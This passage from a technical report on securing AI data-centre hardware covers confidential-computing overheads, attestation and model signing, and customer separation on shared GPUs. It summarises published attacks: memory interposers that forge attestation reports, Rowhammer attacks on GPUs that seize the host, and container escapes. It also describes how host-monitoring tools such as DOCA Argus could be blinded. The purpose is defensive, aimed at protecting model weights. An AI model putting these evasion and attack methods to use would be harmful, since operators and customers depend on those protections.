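| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, tuned | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
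| Yin and Wang, B300 | Serving four models with default settings | 13–28% |
| Yin and Wang, B300 | Serving a 27-billion-parameter model with one setting changed | 9% |

The 9% is the throughput gap between the protected server (4,104 tokens per second) and the fastest unprotected one (4,522). Yin and Wang attribute only about 1% to confidential mode, because the changed setting also slows an unprotected server. The 9% figure is more useful to an operator deciding how many accelerators to buy.

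Loading a model can take much longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gigabyte model with the default software, but only 8.4 seconds after rewriting the loader to use several secure channels at once. Slow loading was already a problem on Hopper. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which an unprotected H100 swapped models faster and had higher throughput than a protected one.

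The two Blackwell tests come from Confidential.ai and Phala, which both have a commercial interest in confidential computing. Both teams compared the same hardware with the protection on and off, which is the right method, and published unflattering results along with the good ones. Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once, so small differences in their numbers mean little. Neither team measured training across several servers.

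When serving models, the slowdown from confidential mode is small enough that an operator with good engineers can leave it on. The decision is harder for training, because losing 10–13% of the speed of a billion dollars of accelerators is like losing $100–130 million of equipment. That is far above the 1–2% cost increase that Petrie and Aarne guessed developers would ordinarily accept for security hardware.

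### Physical attacks since 2025

Two research groups have each published two attacks that break confidential computing using an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and one of its memory modules. All four attacks work against SGX, an older Intel technology that protects individual programs, and three also work against confidential virtual machines.

| Attack | Year | Memory type | Equipment cost | What failed |
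|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of memory under SGX and SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of SGX memory, including its attestation key |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of memory under SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, including Intel's attestation keys |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Integrity of memory under SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, and TDX's launch measurement |

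The attacks exploit two weaknesses in how servers encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. The WireTap and TEE.fail researchers could therefore watch the memory traffic, match encrypted values to known ones and work out secret keys. The processor also cannot check whether encrypted data is current. Battering RAM redirects memory accesses, while DDRop makes the memory discard new data, so the processor reads an old value that still decrypts correctly.

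Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that Intel's earlier chips for personal computers had stronger memory protection, which designers gave up to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix current processors with an update.

An attacker needs control of the server's system software and a short time with the machine open. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) say in *DDRop* that their board takes minutes to install and that the rest of the attack runs in software. They suggest that a dishonest technician, someone handling the server in transit, or a government with legal power over the data centre could get this access.

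A forged report is the worst result for a model's owner. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key from a fully updated machine and used it to sign reports for machines with no protection. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. With DDRop, an attacker can start a malicious virtual machine and replace its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one, and the processor then signs the false report. In either case, a verifier that relied on the report would send the model key to the attacker, who would not need to access the accelerator's memory.

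The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection it offers and that it would not issue a CVE, a public vulnerability identifier, for them. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

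Intel recommended a stricter memory mode, called cryptographic integrity, against attacks like Battering RAM, but this mode only partly protects against DDRop. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it stops an attacker from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but not from forging the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine.

The chipmakers' position is consistent with their technical documents, but it fits poorly with the promise that confidential computing protects customers from the cloud company, whose technicians can open the servers. Customers can reasonably rely on confidential computing against a remote intruder or a curious administrator if the firmware is current. They still depend on the building's guards, cameras and locked racks to stop a technician with an interposer.

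Researchers also continue to find software attacks, which guards do not help against. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change memory protected by SEV-SNP or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another that leaks data from inside AMD processors, including from confidential virtual machines. Confidential computing therefore works best as one layer among several.

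### Who should run the verifier

| Who verifies | Main advantage | What the others have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Knows its devices and reference values best | That a company will judge its own products honestly and keep the service running |
| Operator | Knows which machines it bought and where they are | That the operator reports failures to its customers |
| Customer | Can refuse to release its own key | That the chipmaker's keys and reference values are sound, and that the operator has described its machines correctly |
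| Independent party | Has no hardware to sell | That the verifier is competent, secure and not colluding with the others |

The operator can check more about a machine than anyone else. The Trusted Computing Group lists questions such as whether an approved supplier made the device, whether it is in the expected data centre and whether its code came from an approved source. Customers see little of this, but they can ask the operator for serial numbers and the intended software version, then check the maker's certificates themselves. This works less well when a cloud company designs its own chips, because the same company then makes the hardware, runs it and vouches for it.

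The party that would suffer from a theft should normally control the decryption key. A frontier developer renting accelerators should run its own verifier and use the chipmaker's reference values. An independent verification service is a sensible choice for a small customer that lacks the staff to follow every firmware advisory. A developer with its own data centre should keep the verifier on separate machines, so that an intruder in the cluster cannot change the verification policy.

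Identifying the exact machine also limits the damage from physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of confidential computing now check that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines, and Intel says platform owners can show which ones they control. An attacker who physically compromises a server at home then gains nothing, because its processor is not on the list, but an insider at an approved data centre could still carry out a useful attack.

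The Trusted Computing Group notes that a hash means little until someone links it to an audit or to published code, no matter who runs the verifier. The group suggests that one trusted audit could serve all of a supplier's customers. Suppliers could also publish their programs in a public log that nobody can alter undetected. This would make a malicious version hard to hide, but would not guarantee that anyone had read the code. Outside reviews of the chipmakers' own code also help. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google carried out with Intel in 2025.

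Verifiers also have to avoid rejecting good machines. If a training job needs 1,024 accelerators and each check wrongly fails a sound one 0.1% of the time, all of them would pass in only about 36% of attempts. An operator with an idle cluster will be tempted to loosen the policy. It is safer to repeat the failed check, swap in a spare if the machine fails again, and investigate the rejected machine later.

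### Signing the model files

Attestation covers the software a machine has started, but the model files need a separate check. Someone could have altered the weights before the developer encrypted them, or replaced them with another file encrypted under the same key.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes a common format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, for signing models. The publisher calculates a hash of every file, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, then lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature is a separate file, so signing does not change the model. Before loading the model, the recipient recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the publisher's certificate. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

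The format also accepts certificates that publishers issue to themselves, so the recipient needs a fixed list of acceptable signers. Otherwise, an attacker could alter a model and sign it with a new key. As with firmware, a signature gives no assurance about anything that happened before signing. NVIDIA's signature on Meta's Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not whether anyone tampered with the training data.

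The confidential virtual machine should check the model files after decrypting them, and load the same copy that it checked. If the operator's software checks the files on disk instead, the operator can swap them afterwards.

An outdated model also has a valid signature, so the virtual machine should accept only the manifest the developer intends to use. The developer can build that manifest's hash into the virtual machine's software before the machine starts. The measurement in step 1 then covers the choice of model, so a virtual machine set up to load a different model will not receive the key.

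## Separating customers who share accelerators

Attestation can show that a server started the right software, but it does not stop customers on that server from accessing each other's data. Many customers need only part of a server, or part of one accelerator, so operators put several on the same equipment. The safety of this arrangement depends on how the customers are separated.

### Five ways of sharing

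| What a customer rents | What other customers use at the same time | What keeps them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | The building's network, power and cooling | Separate hardware |
| Whole accelerator | The same host processors, and often the links between accelerators | The hypervisor and the IOMMU |
| Hardware partition | Other parts of the same accelerator | Circuits in the accelerator |
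| Time slice | The same accelerator, in turns | Page tables and the driver |
| Container | The same operating system | That operating system and the software that starts containers |

An operator that rents out whole accelerators usually gives each customer a virtual machine. Circuitry in the host called the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) keeps one customer's accelerator out of another customer's virtual machine by limiting which parts of the host's memory each device can reach.

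NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature can split one accelerator into up to seven hardware partitions, each with its own share of the memory and computing units.

With time slicing, customers' programs take turns using the whole accelerator, often for a fraction of a second each. Each program's data can stay in the accelerator's memory between turns, alongside other customers' data. Separation depends on page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. The driver, the software the host uses to control the accelerator, writes these tables and should give each program access only to its own memory.

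A container packages a program with the files it needs but runs on the host's operating system, so it starts faster than a virtual machine. The operator can attach a whole accelerator, a partition or a time slice to a container. In all three cases, customers in separate containers on one host share an operating system.

### Five Rowhammer attacks on GPUs

Rowhammer repeatedly accesses rows of memory, which can drain the electric charge from cells in neighbouring rows before the chip's next regular refresh restores it. Page tables do not prevent this, because the attacker only has to access its own memory. The chips' built-in defence, target row refresh, looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. All five attacks below got past it, and each needed only permission to run an ordinary program on the GPU.

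| Attack | Cards on which bits changed | What the attacker gained | Further defence defeated | Defence that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | Ruined another user's model | None | Error-correcting memory |
| GDDRHammer (April 2026) | RTX A6000 | Access to all GPU and host memory | Page tables | Error-correcting memory, IOMMU |
| GeForge (April 2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | The same, and control of the host | Page tables | Error-correcting memory where the card has it, IOMMU |
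| GPUBreach (April 2026) | RTX A6000 | Other programs' keys and model weights, and control of the host | Page tables, IOMMU | Error-correcting memory |
| GPUThor (August 2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Repeated crashes, and control of the host | Error-correcting memory, and once the IOMMU as well | IOMMU, in most cases |

The RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, uses GDDR6 memory instead of the HBM in the largest accelerators. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, tested four banks (sections) of one card's memory for about 30 hours each and changed eight bits. They then placed another user's image-recognition models over some of the bits they could change. Changing one bit reduced the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80.26% to 0.08%.

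A single bit can do this because the model stores each weight as a 16-bit number, and some of those bits set the number's scale. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps the rest of the calculation. Two of the four weak spots the team tried affected this bit. The other two affected less important bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

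NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores check bits alongside the data. On the A6000, ECC can repair one changed bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. That would have stopped GPUHammer, which never changed more than one bit in a row of memory. But ECC takes up 6.25% of the card's memory and slowed AI workloads by 3–10% in the GPUHammer tests, so systems with such cards often leave it off.

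### From the GPU to the whole server

In April 2026, three groups published attacks on the page tables that a GPU keeps in its own memory. An attacker who changes one bit in the right entry can then rewrite their own page tables and reach memory that belongs to others.

Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards in *GDDRHammer*, which provides the best evidence of how common the weakness is. They changed bits on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s but on none of eight cards from the next generation, the RTX 6000 Ada. Once they found a suitable weak spot, they needed 63 seconds on average to gain access to all of the host's memory. The attack worked with ECC and the IOMMU off. Both conditions are realistic, since GDDR6 cards come with ECC off and, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the default start-up settings also leave the IOMMU disabled.

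*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, describes similar results on the RTX 3060, an ordinary desktop card. Tom's Hardware reports 1,171 changed bits on that card and 202 on an A6000. This attack, too, could reach the host's memory only without the IOMMU.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a compromised GPU took control of its host with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU worked as designed, but it has to let the GPU write messages for its driver, and the driver did not check them properly. The GPU sent a malformed message that made the driver overwrite part of the operating system's memory. The paper reports the weakness in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05 and recommends that the driver check everything the GPU sends.

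Before attacking the host, the team copied secret keys and a language model's weights from other programs' GPU memory. It also altered one instruction in NVIDIA's math library, which reduced the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero. The image models' weights did not change, so an operator who checked their hashes would have found nothing wrong.

All of these attacks assumed that ECC was off. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

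### How GPUThor got past error correction

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came from the same University of Toronto laboratory as GPUHammer and GPUBreach. Earlier attacks directed much of their effort at decoy rows, to draw the built-in defence away from the target, while GPUThor concentrated more of its effort on the rows next to the target. With ECC off, it changed between about 73,000 and 378,000 bits per gigabyte, depending on the card, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. When so many bits change, two or three sometimes land in the same 16-byte block.

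Two changed bits are more than ECC can repair. The GPU detects the error, stops every program and needs a reset. On an A6000 with ECC on, the team caused about one such error an hour. If each recovery took around 20 minutes, the team's estimate for a cloud server, the machine would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

Three changed bits can produce the same ECC check result as one. The circuitry then changes the wrong bit, reports a successful correction and lets the program continue with bad data. The team found one such silent error in four banks and used it to take control of the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Detected errors can also be used in an attack, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one. The team found 94 detected errors in the same banks, 26 of them suitable for an attack, and showed that 10 milliseconds was long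 enough to take over the host if the IOMMU was off.

Finding a usable error took four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. Hu and colleagues report that the card has 384 banks. If the other banks are like these four, the card contains roughly 100 silent errors. That estimate rests on a single case and could be far off, but it suggests that a patient attacker with one of these cards has a fair chance of finding a silent error.

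The GPUThor team took over hosts with ECC enabled using only one of its four models of card, the A6000. The other three were rented, and the cloud provider gave customers no way to turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly reports that the team did so with all four.

In August 2026, NVIDIA advised using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors, reviewing how customers share GPUs and choosing data centre products where security matters more, according to a summary by OSG (2026), an American research computing consortium. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the attack on the host. That claim is true of the 26 detected errors but too optimistic about the silent one. The team planned to release its code in November, so operators of these cards should assume that others can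 repeat the attack.

### What the attacks do not show about data centre accelerators

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer bit flip in the HBM of a working accelerator. GPUHammer tested four banks of an A100, a data centre accelerator with HBM2e, and GPUThor tested one gigabyte of memory on an A30, which has HBM2. Neither produced any bit flips. GPUThor also failed to flip bits on several other cards, including the newer L4 and L40 and the A10, which uses GDDR6 and is from the same generation as the A6000. None of the five teams reports trying to flip bits on an H100 or on a Blackwell accelerator with HBM.

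These samples are small, and HBM is not inherently immune. The GPUHammer paper cites test-bench experiments that changed bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 accesses to a row, compared with about 12,300 on the A6000. Newer HBM also corrects some errors inside the memory chip, so tests could miss single changed bits. Lin and colleagues say only that this correction makes an attack more difficult, so The Hacker News (2025) went too far in writing that it leaves the H100 unaffected.

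Lin and colleagues warn in the GPUThor paper that three changed bits could also defeat the ECC on the A100 and later server GPUs. An attacker would first have to change three bits close together, and no one has yet changed even one on these GPUs. Crashing another customer's work should also be harder, because these accelerators can often confine a memory error to the program that encounters it.

No one has yet broken hardware partitions with these attacks, largely because the partitions haven't been tested against them. MIG gives each customer separate memory channels, so two customers' data never share a bank, and one customer cannot disturb the other's rows. A customer might still be able to corrupt the page tables for its own partition and try to escape it. GPUBreach lists the result as unknown, both for MIG and for confidential computing, which assigns whole GPUs to one customer.

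Partitions and virtual machines can also leak information without any bits being changed. A side channel is an indirect clue, such as how long an operation takes, that lets one customer infer what another is doing. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) attack across virtual machines using the TLB, a small store where a GPU keeps recent address translations. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier attack between MIG partitions. Even whole accelerators are not fully separate if they share links. The GPUThor paper cites work on side channels over the connections between GPUs.

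All the Rowhammer results come from researchers' own or rented machines, and none of the papers reports an attack on a real cloud customer.

### Container escapes

A customer can sometimes escape a container without attacking the memory hardware. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs, has to do part of its work with high privileges on the host, before the container's restrictions fully apply. A mistake at that point can let a malicious container reach the host's files and then take over the server, including every other customer's container on it.

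NVIDIA fixed three such flaws in ten months:

| Flaw | Fix released | Affected toolkit versions | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |

The second flaw bypassed the fix for the first, so an operator that updated promptly in September was still exposed until February. The security company Wiz found the first and third flaws, which NVIDIA rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Many operators install the toolkit as part of NVIDIA's GPU Operator, a package for managing GPUs across a cluster. They need version 25.3.1 or later of that package to have all three fixes.

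For most operators of data centre accelerators, these flaws were a more serious threat than Rowhammer. They did not depend on the type of memory, so they affected servers with H100s as much as those with workstation cards, and an attacker did not need days of preparation. But they were much easier to fix, because an operator can update the toolkit but cannot replace the memory on a card. Because three flaws appeared so close together, operators should expect more and not rely on containers alone to separate customers. Operators can run each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine, so that an escape leads only to that customer's own operating system.

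### Choosing how much to separate

A customer should get a whole machine if it wants control of the host, as in bare-metal rental, or if its model is valuable enough to attract state attackers. The same applies to a customer that runs its own code on any of the four GDDR6 cards that GPUThor affects, unless the operator can confirm that ECC and the IOMMU are on and that the driver is current. A frontier developer renting accelerators should require exclusive use in its contract, because it usually cannot see who else is using a server.

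For other customers who do not trust each other, a sensible default is to give each one a whole accelerator in a separate virtual machine. The driver then runs inside the customer's virtual machine. An attack like GPUBreach would only give customers control of a machine they already control, and the IOMMU should keep the attack from reaching other customers' machines. If a customer gets a whole accelerator in a container instead, the driver belongs to the shared host, and the same attack would expose every customer on that host.

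Hardware partitions on accelerators with HBM are reasonable for small customers whose data is not especially sensitive. Time slices suit teams within one company, or people who would trust each other with the data anyway.

Separation requires the most extra hardware when each customer needs little computing capacity. Suppose ten customers each need 30% of an accelerator, and the operator's servers hold eight accelerators each. Partitions are allocated in sevenths of an accelerator, so each customer needs three sevenths and only two customers fit on one accelerator, compared with three under time slicing.

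| Option | Accelerators needed | Share of capacity in use | Hardware compared with time slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine each | 80 | 4% | 20 times |
| Whole accelerator each | 10 | 30% | 2.5 times |
| Hardware partition each | 5 | 60% | 1.25 times |
| Time slices | 4 | 75% | Same |

In this example, moving from time slices to partitions is worthwhile because it takes only one more accelerator and provides a much stronger barrier. Giving each of these customers a whole machine would waste far too much capacity. But a customer that keeps all eight accelerators busy can rent the whole server without wasting any, so the operator can give its largest customers the best separation.

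The Next Web points out that this conflicts with the business of neoclouds, which sell shared GPU time by the hour. These companies will be tempted to fit as many customers as possible on each card. Customers should ask which kind of sharing they are paying for, since "a GPU" on a price list could mean any of the arrangements in the last four rows of the first table.

### Cleaning up between customers

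A whole machine separates customers only if nothing from the last one remains when the next arrives. After a bare-metal rental, the operator should assume that the customer changed anything it could reach:

| What may remain | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Data in the accelerators, including their small on-chip memories | Overwrites it and resets the accelerators |
| Data in the host's memory and on its drives | Cuts the power, then destroys the drives' encryption keys or overwrites the drives |
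| Altered firmware or start-up settings | Compares them with reference values and the approved configuration, and reinstalls them if they differ |
| New accounts or passwords on the BMC | Removes them and sets new passwords |
| Protections that the customer turned off | Confirms that ECC, the IOMMU and Secure Boot are on |
| Worn-out memory | Compares error counts and replaced rows with the figures from before the rental |

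The operator should run the clean-up from its management network, with the server cut off from other machines, and finish with a fresh attestation. It can test the erasure by filling an accelerator's memory with a known pattern, running the clean-up and then searching for the pattern. LeftoverLocals showed why the search should include the on-chip memories, which an ordinary wipe of the main memory can miss.

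Error counts matter because Rowhammer can leave lasting effects. The A6000 has eight spare rows in each bank and uses one up after each error it cannot repair. The GPUThor team exhausted a bank's spares within 18 hours, which qualifies the card for warranty replacement. A hostile customer could therefore hand back a card that will fail for the next customer. A sudden rise in corrected errors can also reveal an attack in progress. But silent errors do not trigger a row replacement, and the team found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, so a normal count does not rule out an attack.

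When customers share an accelerator, the operator has fewer options. If the accelerator is partitioned, the operator can delete a departing customer's partition and create a new one. If customers share it through time slices, the operator cannot reset it without stopping everyone else's work, so it has to rely on the driver to clear the memory before another customer can use it. The operator should still reset the accelerator at regular intervals, when it can move the remaining customers elsewhere.

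Clean-up also takes machines out of use. If it takes half an hour, the operator loses about 2% of the machine's time when customers stay for a day, but a third when they stay for an hour. An operator that rents whole machines by the hour therefore has a strong incentive to skip steps. It can avoid this by setting a minimum rental period, or by keeping a few spare machines so that customers do not have to wait while it checks a returned one.

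## Running security vendors' tools on AI hardware

Attestation and cleaning confirm a server's condition before a job starts. The operator must also detect attackers who break in while the job is running, and most operators buy tools for this from security vendors. The usual tool is an agent, a program that runs on the server's operating system, monitors other programs and reports suspicious activity to a console. On an AI server, the agent takes processor time from the customer's work, and malware that takes control of the operating system can stop the agent or feed it false information.

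Some chipmakers therefore let security vendors run their tools on a separate processor, or supply the vendors with data from it. The chipmaker doesn't have to develop the protection alone, and customers have another reason to buy the extra processor. The best-documented example is NVIDIA's BlueField DPU, a network card with its own processors found in many AI servers.

### What the DPU can see

The DPU can inspect any network traffic that passes through it. Vendors can use NVIDIA's DOCA Flow library to build firewalls that run in the card's circuits. A basic firewall of this kind can identify which addresses are communicating and block a connection even when the contents are encrypted, but it cannot read those contents. Palo Alto Networks lets customers send selected traffic to a separate cluster of firewalls for closer inspection.

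The DPU can also read the host's memory directly, without going through the host's operating system. NVIDIA's DOCA Argus, launched in April 2025, uses this to watch the operating system from outside. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, it works like this:

1. Argus identifies which version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the host is running. It then loads a map of where that version keeps its records.
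2. It copies selected parts of the host's memory and decodes them into lists of running programs, open files and network connections.
3. It compares these lists with a set of rules.
4. It reports matches as events, which are for information, or alerts, which someone should investigate.

A reverse shell is a program that connects out to an intruder's computer and takes commands from it. When an intruder starts one, the kernel's records show a program whose input comes from a remote connection. Ordinary programs rarely work that way, so Argus raises a high-severity alert.

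Argus is most useful for containers, because every container started from the same image should run the same programs. Argus hashes all programs and libraries as they run and compares the hashes with the original image. It raises an alert if a program was not in the image or has changed since.

### Why malware has trouble switching it off

Argus runs on the DPU's own processors and operating system. This gives it an advantage over ordinary tools, because malware on the host has no agent to stop. But NVIDIA overstates the protection when it describes Argus as invisible to attackers and says they cannot tamper with or bypass the policies that BlueField enforces.

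Someone who controls the host can see that it contains a BlueField card, but can't easily tell whether the card is running Argus. More importantly, Argus depends on how the host is set up. NVIDIA's instructions say to start the host with its IOMMU in passthrough mode, which lets the card read all of the host's memory. An attacker with full control of the host, or a customer renting the server as bare metal, could change this setting and restart. Argus reports when it fails to collect data, so the attacker could probably stop it from monitoring the host, but not without being noticed. The operator should treat it as an alarm if Argus reports a failure or stops reporting.

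An attacker inside the kernel could also falsify the records that Argus reads. NVIDIA gave Argus an alert for hidden programs, which addresses the simplest version of this attack, but nobody has published a test of how well Argus detects more skilled attempts.

Passthrough mode also lifts the IOMMU's limits on devices that the host's operating system controls, though it keeps them for accelerators assigned to virtual machines. An operator that runs containers directly on the host therefore loses much of the protection that stopped GDDRHammer and GeForge from reaching the host's memory. The operator can avoid this by giving each customer a virtual machine.

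The operator should also set the BlueField card to zero-trust mode, which prevents an administrator on the host from reconfiguring it. In the ordinary DPU mode, the host can reconfigure the card, so an intruder there might be able to replace the card's monitoring software.

### What reaches the vendor's console

Each Argus message describes one piece of activity. A message about a network connection, for example, gives the program's path, hash and full command line, the user it runs as, the remote address and the number of bytes sent. Two common open-source tools, Fluent Bit and Vector, can forward these messages to almost any vendor's console. Export is off by default, and until an operator enables it, Argus only writes log files on the DPU.

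Argus normally sends one message per second about each GPU's performance. For the 7,200 GPUs in 100 GB200 racks, that comes to about 622 million messages a day, not counting messages about other activity such as opening files. Many consoles are priced by the amount of data they take in, so the operator should decide which messages security staff need and keep the rest at the site.

An older version of the Argus manual in NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation* states that Argus does not violate privacy because it takes information only from kernel structures. This appears to conflict with the current list of messages, which includes commands typed into the Bash shell. Bash keeps those commands in its own memory, not the kernel's. They can contain passwords and access keys. If the vendor hosts the console, those secrets leave the data centre, so the operator should remove command lines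 from the messages or keep the console on its own premises.

### What stays out of view

Much of an AI server lies outside what Argus watches:

- Argus reads the host's memory, not the accelerator's. It reports how busy each GPU is but does not examine the weights or programs inside.
- Its connection records cover TCP, the ordinary internet protocol. Accelerators in different racks mostly exchange data by RDMA, which bypasses the kernel's TCP records, and traffic on NVLink never reaches the DPU.
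- The DPU cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so Argus should see little of what happens inside.
- Argus looks at the operating system's records, so altered firmware on the BMC or in the UEFI can escape it. Brian Dunphy of Eclypsium, which sells firmware monitoring, makes the same complaint about security tools in general in Techzine's *Blind trust in hardware vendors is always a bad idea*.
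- NVIDIA has tested Argus with only one family of hypervisor, KVM, and it records commands from only one shell, Bash.

Argus also scans repeatedly, with a pause between scans that the operator can set. If it scans once a second, a program that runs for a tenth of a second has only about a 10% chance of being active during a scan, although it may leave other traces.

The most important conflict is with confidential computing. A tool that let the operator watch every program in a confidential virtual machine would defeat the machine's purpose. The customer therefore has to monitor its virtual machine from inside, while the operator watches the network traffic around it.

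### Products and announcements

Check Point (2024), an Israeli firewall maker, announced AI Cloud Protect for BlueField in March 2024. *Check Point & NVIDIA launch AI Cloud Protect for secure AI use* (Harme, 2025) reported that the product went on sale about 19 months later. Trend Micro (2025), a Japanese vendor, announced its BlueField product the week Check Point's went on sale. Palo Alto Networks (2026) followed in January 2026 with its Prisma AIRS firewall, and in June it described a second integration in *Reinventing Security for the Agentic NVIDIA AI Factory* (2026). CrowdStrike (2026) announced its plans for Argus the same day.

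| Vendor and tool | Where the tool runs | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point AI Cloud Protect | On the DPU | Blocks network attacks and uses Argus to watch programs | On sale for BlueField-3, with pilots at financial firms |
| Trend Micro AI Factory EDR | On the DPU | Compares Argus data with Trend Micro's records of known threats | On offer since October 2025 |
| Palo Alto Networks Prisma AIRS | On the DPU | Firewall | In NVIDIA's validated design since January 2026 |
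| Palo Alto Networks Cortex XSIAM | In the vendor's console | Analyses Argus data beside other security records | Customers can download the connection |
| CrowdStrike Falcon Next-Gen SIEM | In the vendor's console | Would do much the same | Announced in June 2026 |
| Trend Micro's link to DOCA Vault | On the DPU | Would block unauthorised access to files | In development |

A validated design is a combination of equipment and software that NVIDIA recommends. Ozery's *NVIDIA BlueField-Powered Cybersecurity and Acceleration Arrive on NVIDIA Enterprise AI Factory* lists nine software platforms that joined the Enterprise AI Factory design in January 2026, including products from Check Point, Palo Alto Networks and Trend Micro. Inclusion is good evidence that the products work together, but not that they catch attackers.

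The Ozery list covers RTX PRO servers, which are much smaller than a Vera Rubin rack. Check Point validated its product on RTX PRO servers with BlueField-3 and says support for BlueField-4 will follow. Palo Alto Networks also describes its BlueField-4 protections as a future step. Vera Rubin trays contain BlueField-4, so a buyer should ask each vendor for a version that already runs on that card.

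CrowdStrike's Falcon platform joined the validated design in May 2025, but the company announced its use of Argus data later, and only as a plan. In the June announcement, CrowdStrike said it "will integrate" Argus and included a disclaimer telling customers to base purchases on currently available features. In October, CrowdStrike (2026) added a planned connection to Sentry, NVIDIA's hardware watchdog for AI agents. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Starts OpenShell Work and Plans NVIDIA Sentry Link* (2026) reports that Sentry is due in early 2027 and that CrowdStrike gave no date for the connection.

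DOCA Vault would extend the DPU's role from monitoring to blocking. The DPU presents network storage to the host as if it were a local drive, so every request for a file passes through the card. *Driving Security at the Speed of AI Agents with NVIDIA DOCA*, from Trend Micro's AI security business, TrendAI, gives the example of one customer's container trying to open another customer's model. Argus identifies the program making the request, and Vault blocks the request before the host receives any data. An attacker who takes over a program that is allowed to read the model would still be able to read it.

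Other chipmakers offer narrower versions. In February 2025 Cisco announced network switches that run its Hypershield firewall on built-in AMD Pensando DPUs. Malware on a server cannot easily disable a firewall in a separate switch, but the firewall can inspect only passing traffic and can't identify which program sent it. Intel's Threat Detection Technology gives security agents data from the processor's performance counters and lets them use the processor's built-in graphics unit to scan memory. CrowdStrike adopted the scanning in 2022, but its agent still runs on the host, so it lacks the main advantage of a DPU. Intel also designed the scanning mostly for personal computers.

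### Measuring detection and cost

Nobody outside these companies appears to have published a measurement of how many attacks Argus detects or how much it slows a server. NVIDIA says Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than existing tools that work without an agent, and that it eliminates false positives. It does not name those tools or describe a test. Check Point claims "zero performance impact".

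The performance claim is plausible because Argus does its analysis on the DPU and copies only small parts of the host's memory. But the analysis still uses DPU cores that the operator may also need for networking and storage. In *Packet Filtering with VPP on BlueField-3 Arm Cores and 100G NICs*, Haryachyy (2026) tested how BlueField-3's 16 cores handle packet filtering, then tried a faster driver in a follow-up. Such tests help an operator judge the card's capacity, but neither involves Argus.

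The claim about false positives is not credible as a general statement, because several alerts depend on thresholds the operator chooses, such as how much data a connection may carry. A backup job can cross that threshold and trigger the same alert as a thief copying model weights.

An operator can run its own trial on a few servers. It measures the same training job several times with the tool on and off, then carries out harmless actions that the tool should notice, such as running a program that is missing from the container's image. If the tool catches 20 out of 20 such actions, the operator can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of actions of that kind. The detection rate in real attacks will be lower, because skilled attackers will try other things. False alarms deserve as much attention, because one per server each month adds up to 60 a day across the 1,800 compute trays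 in 100 GB200 racks.

Trend Micro's *TrendAI Delivers Security by Design for AI Factories Powered by NVIDIA* (2026) describes how to try the company's agent in a simulated data centre before buying equipment. The simulation is a cheap way to check that the messages arrive and make sense, but it cannot replace a speed test on real hardware.

### Sabotage or a faulty chip

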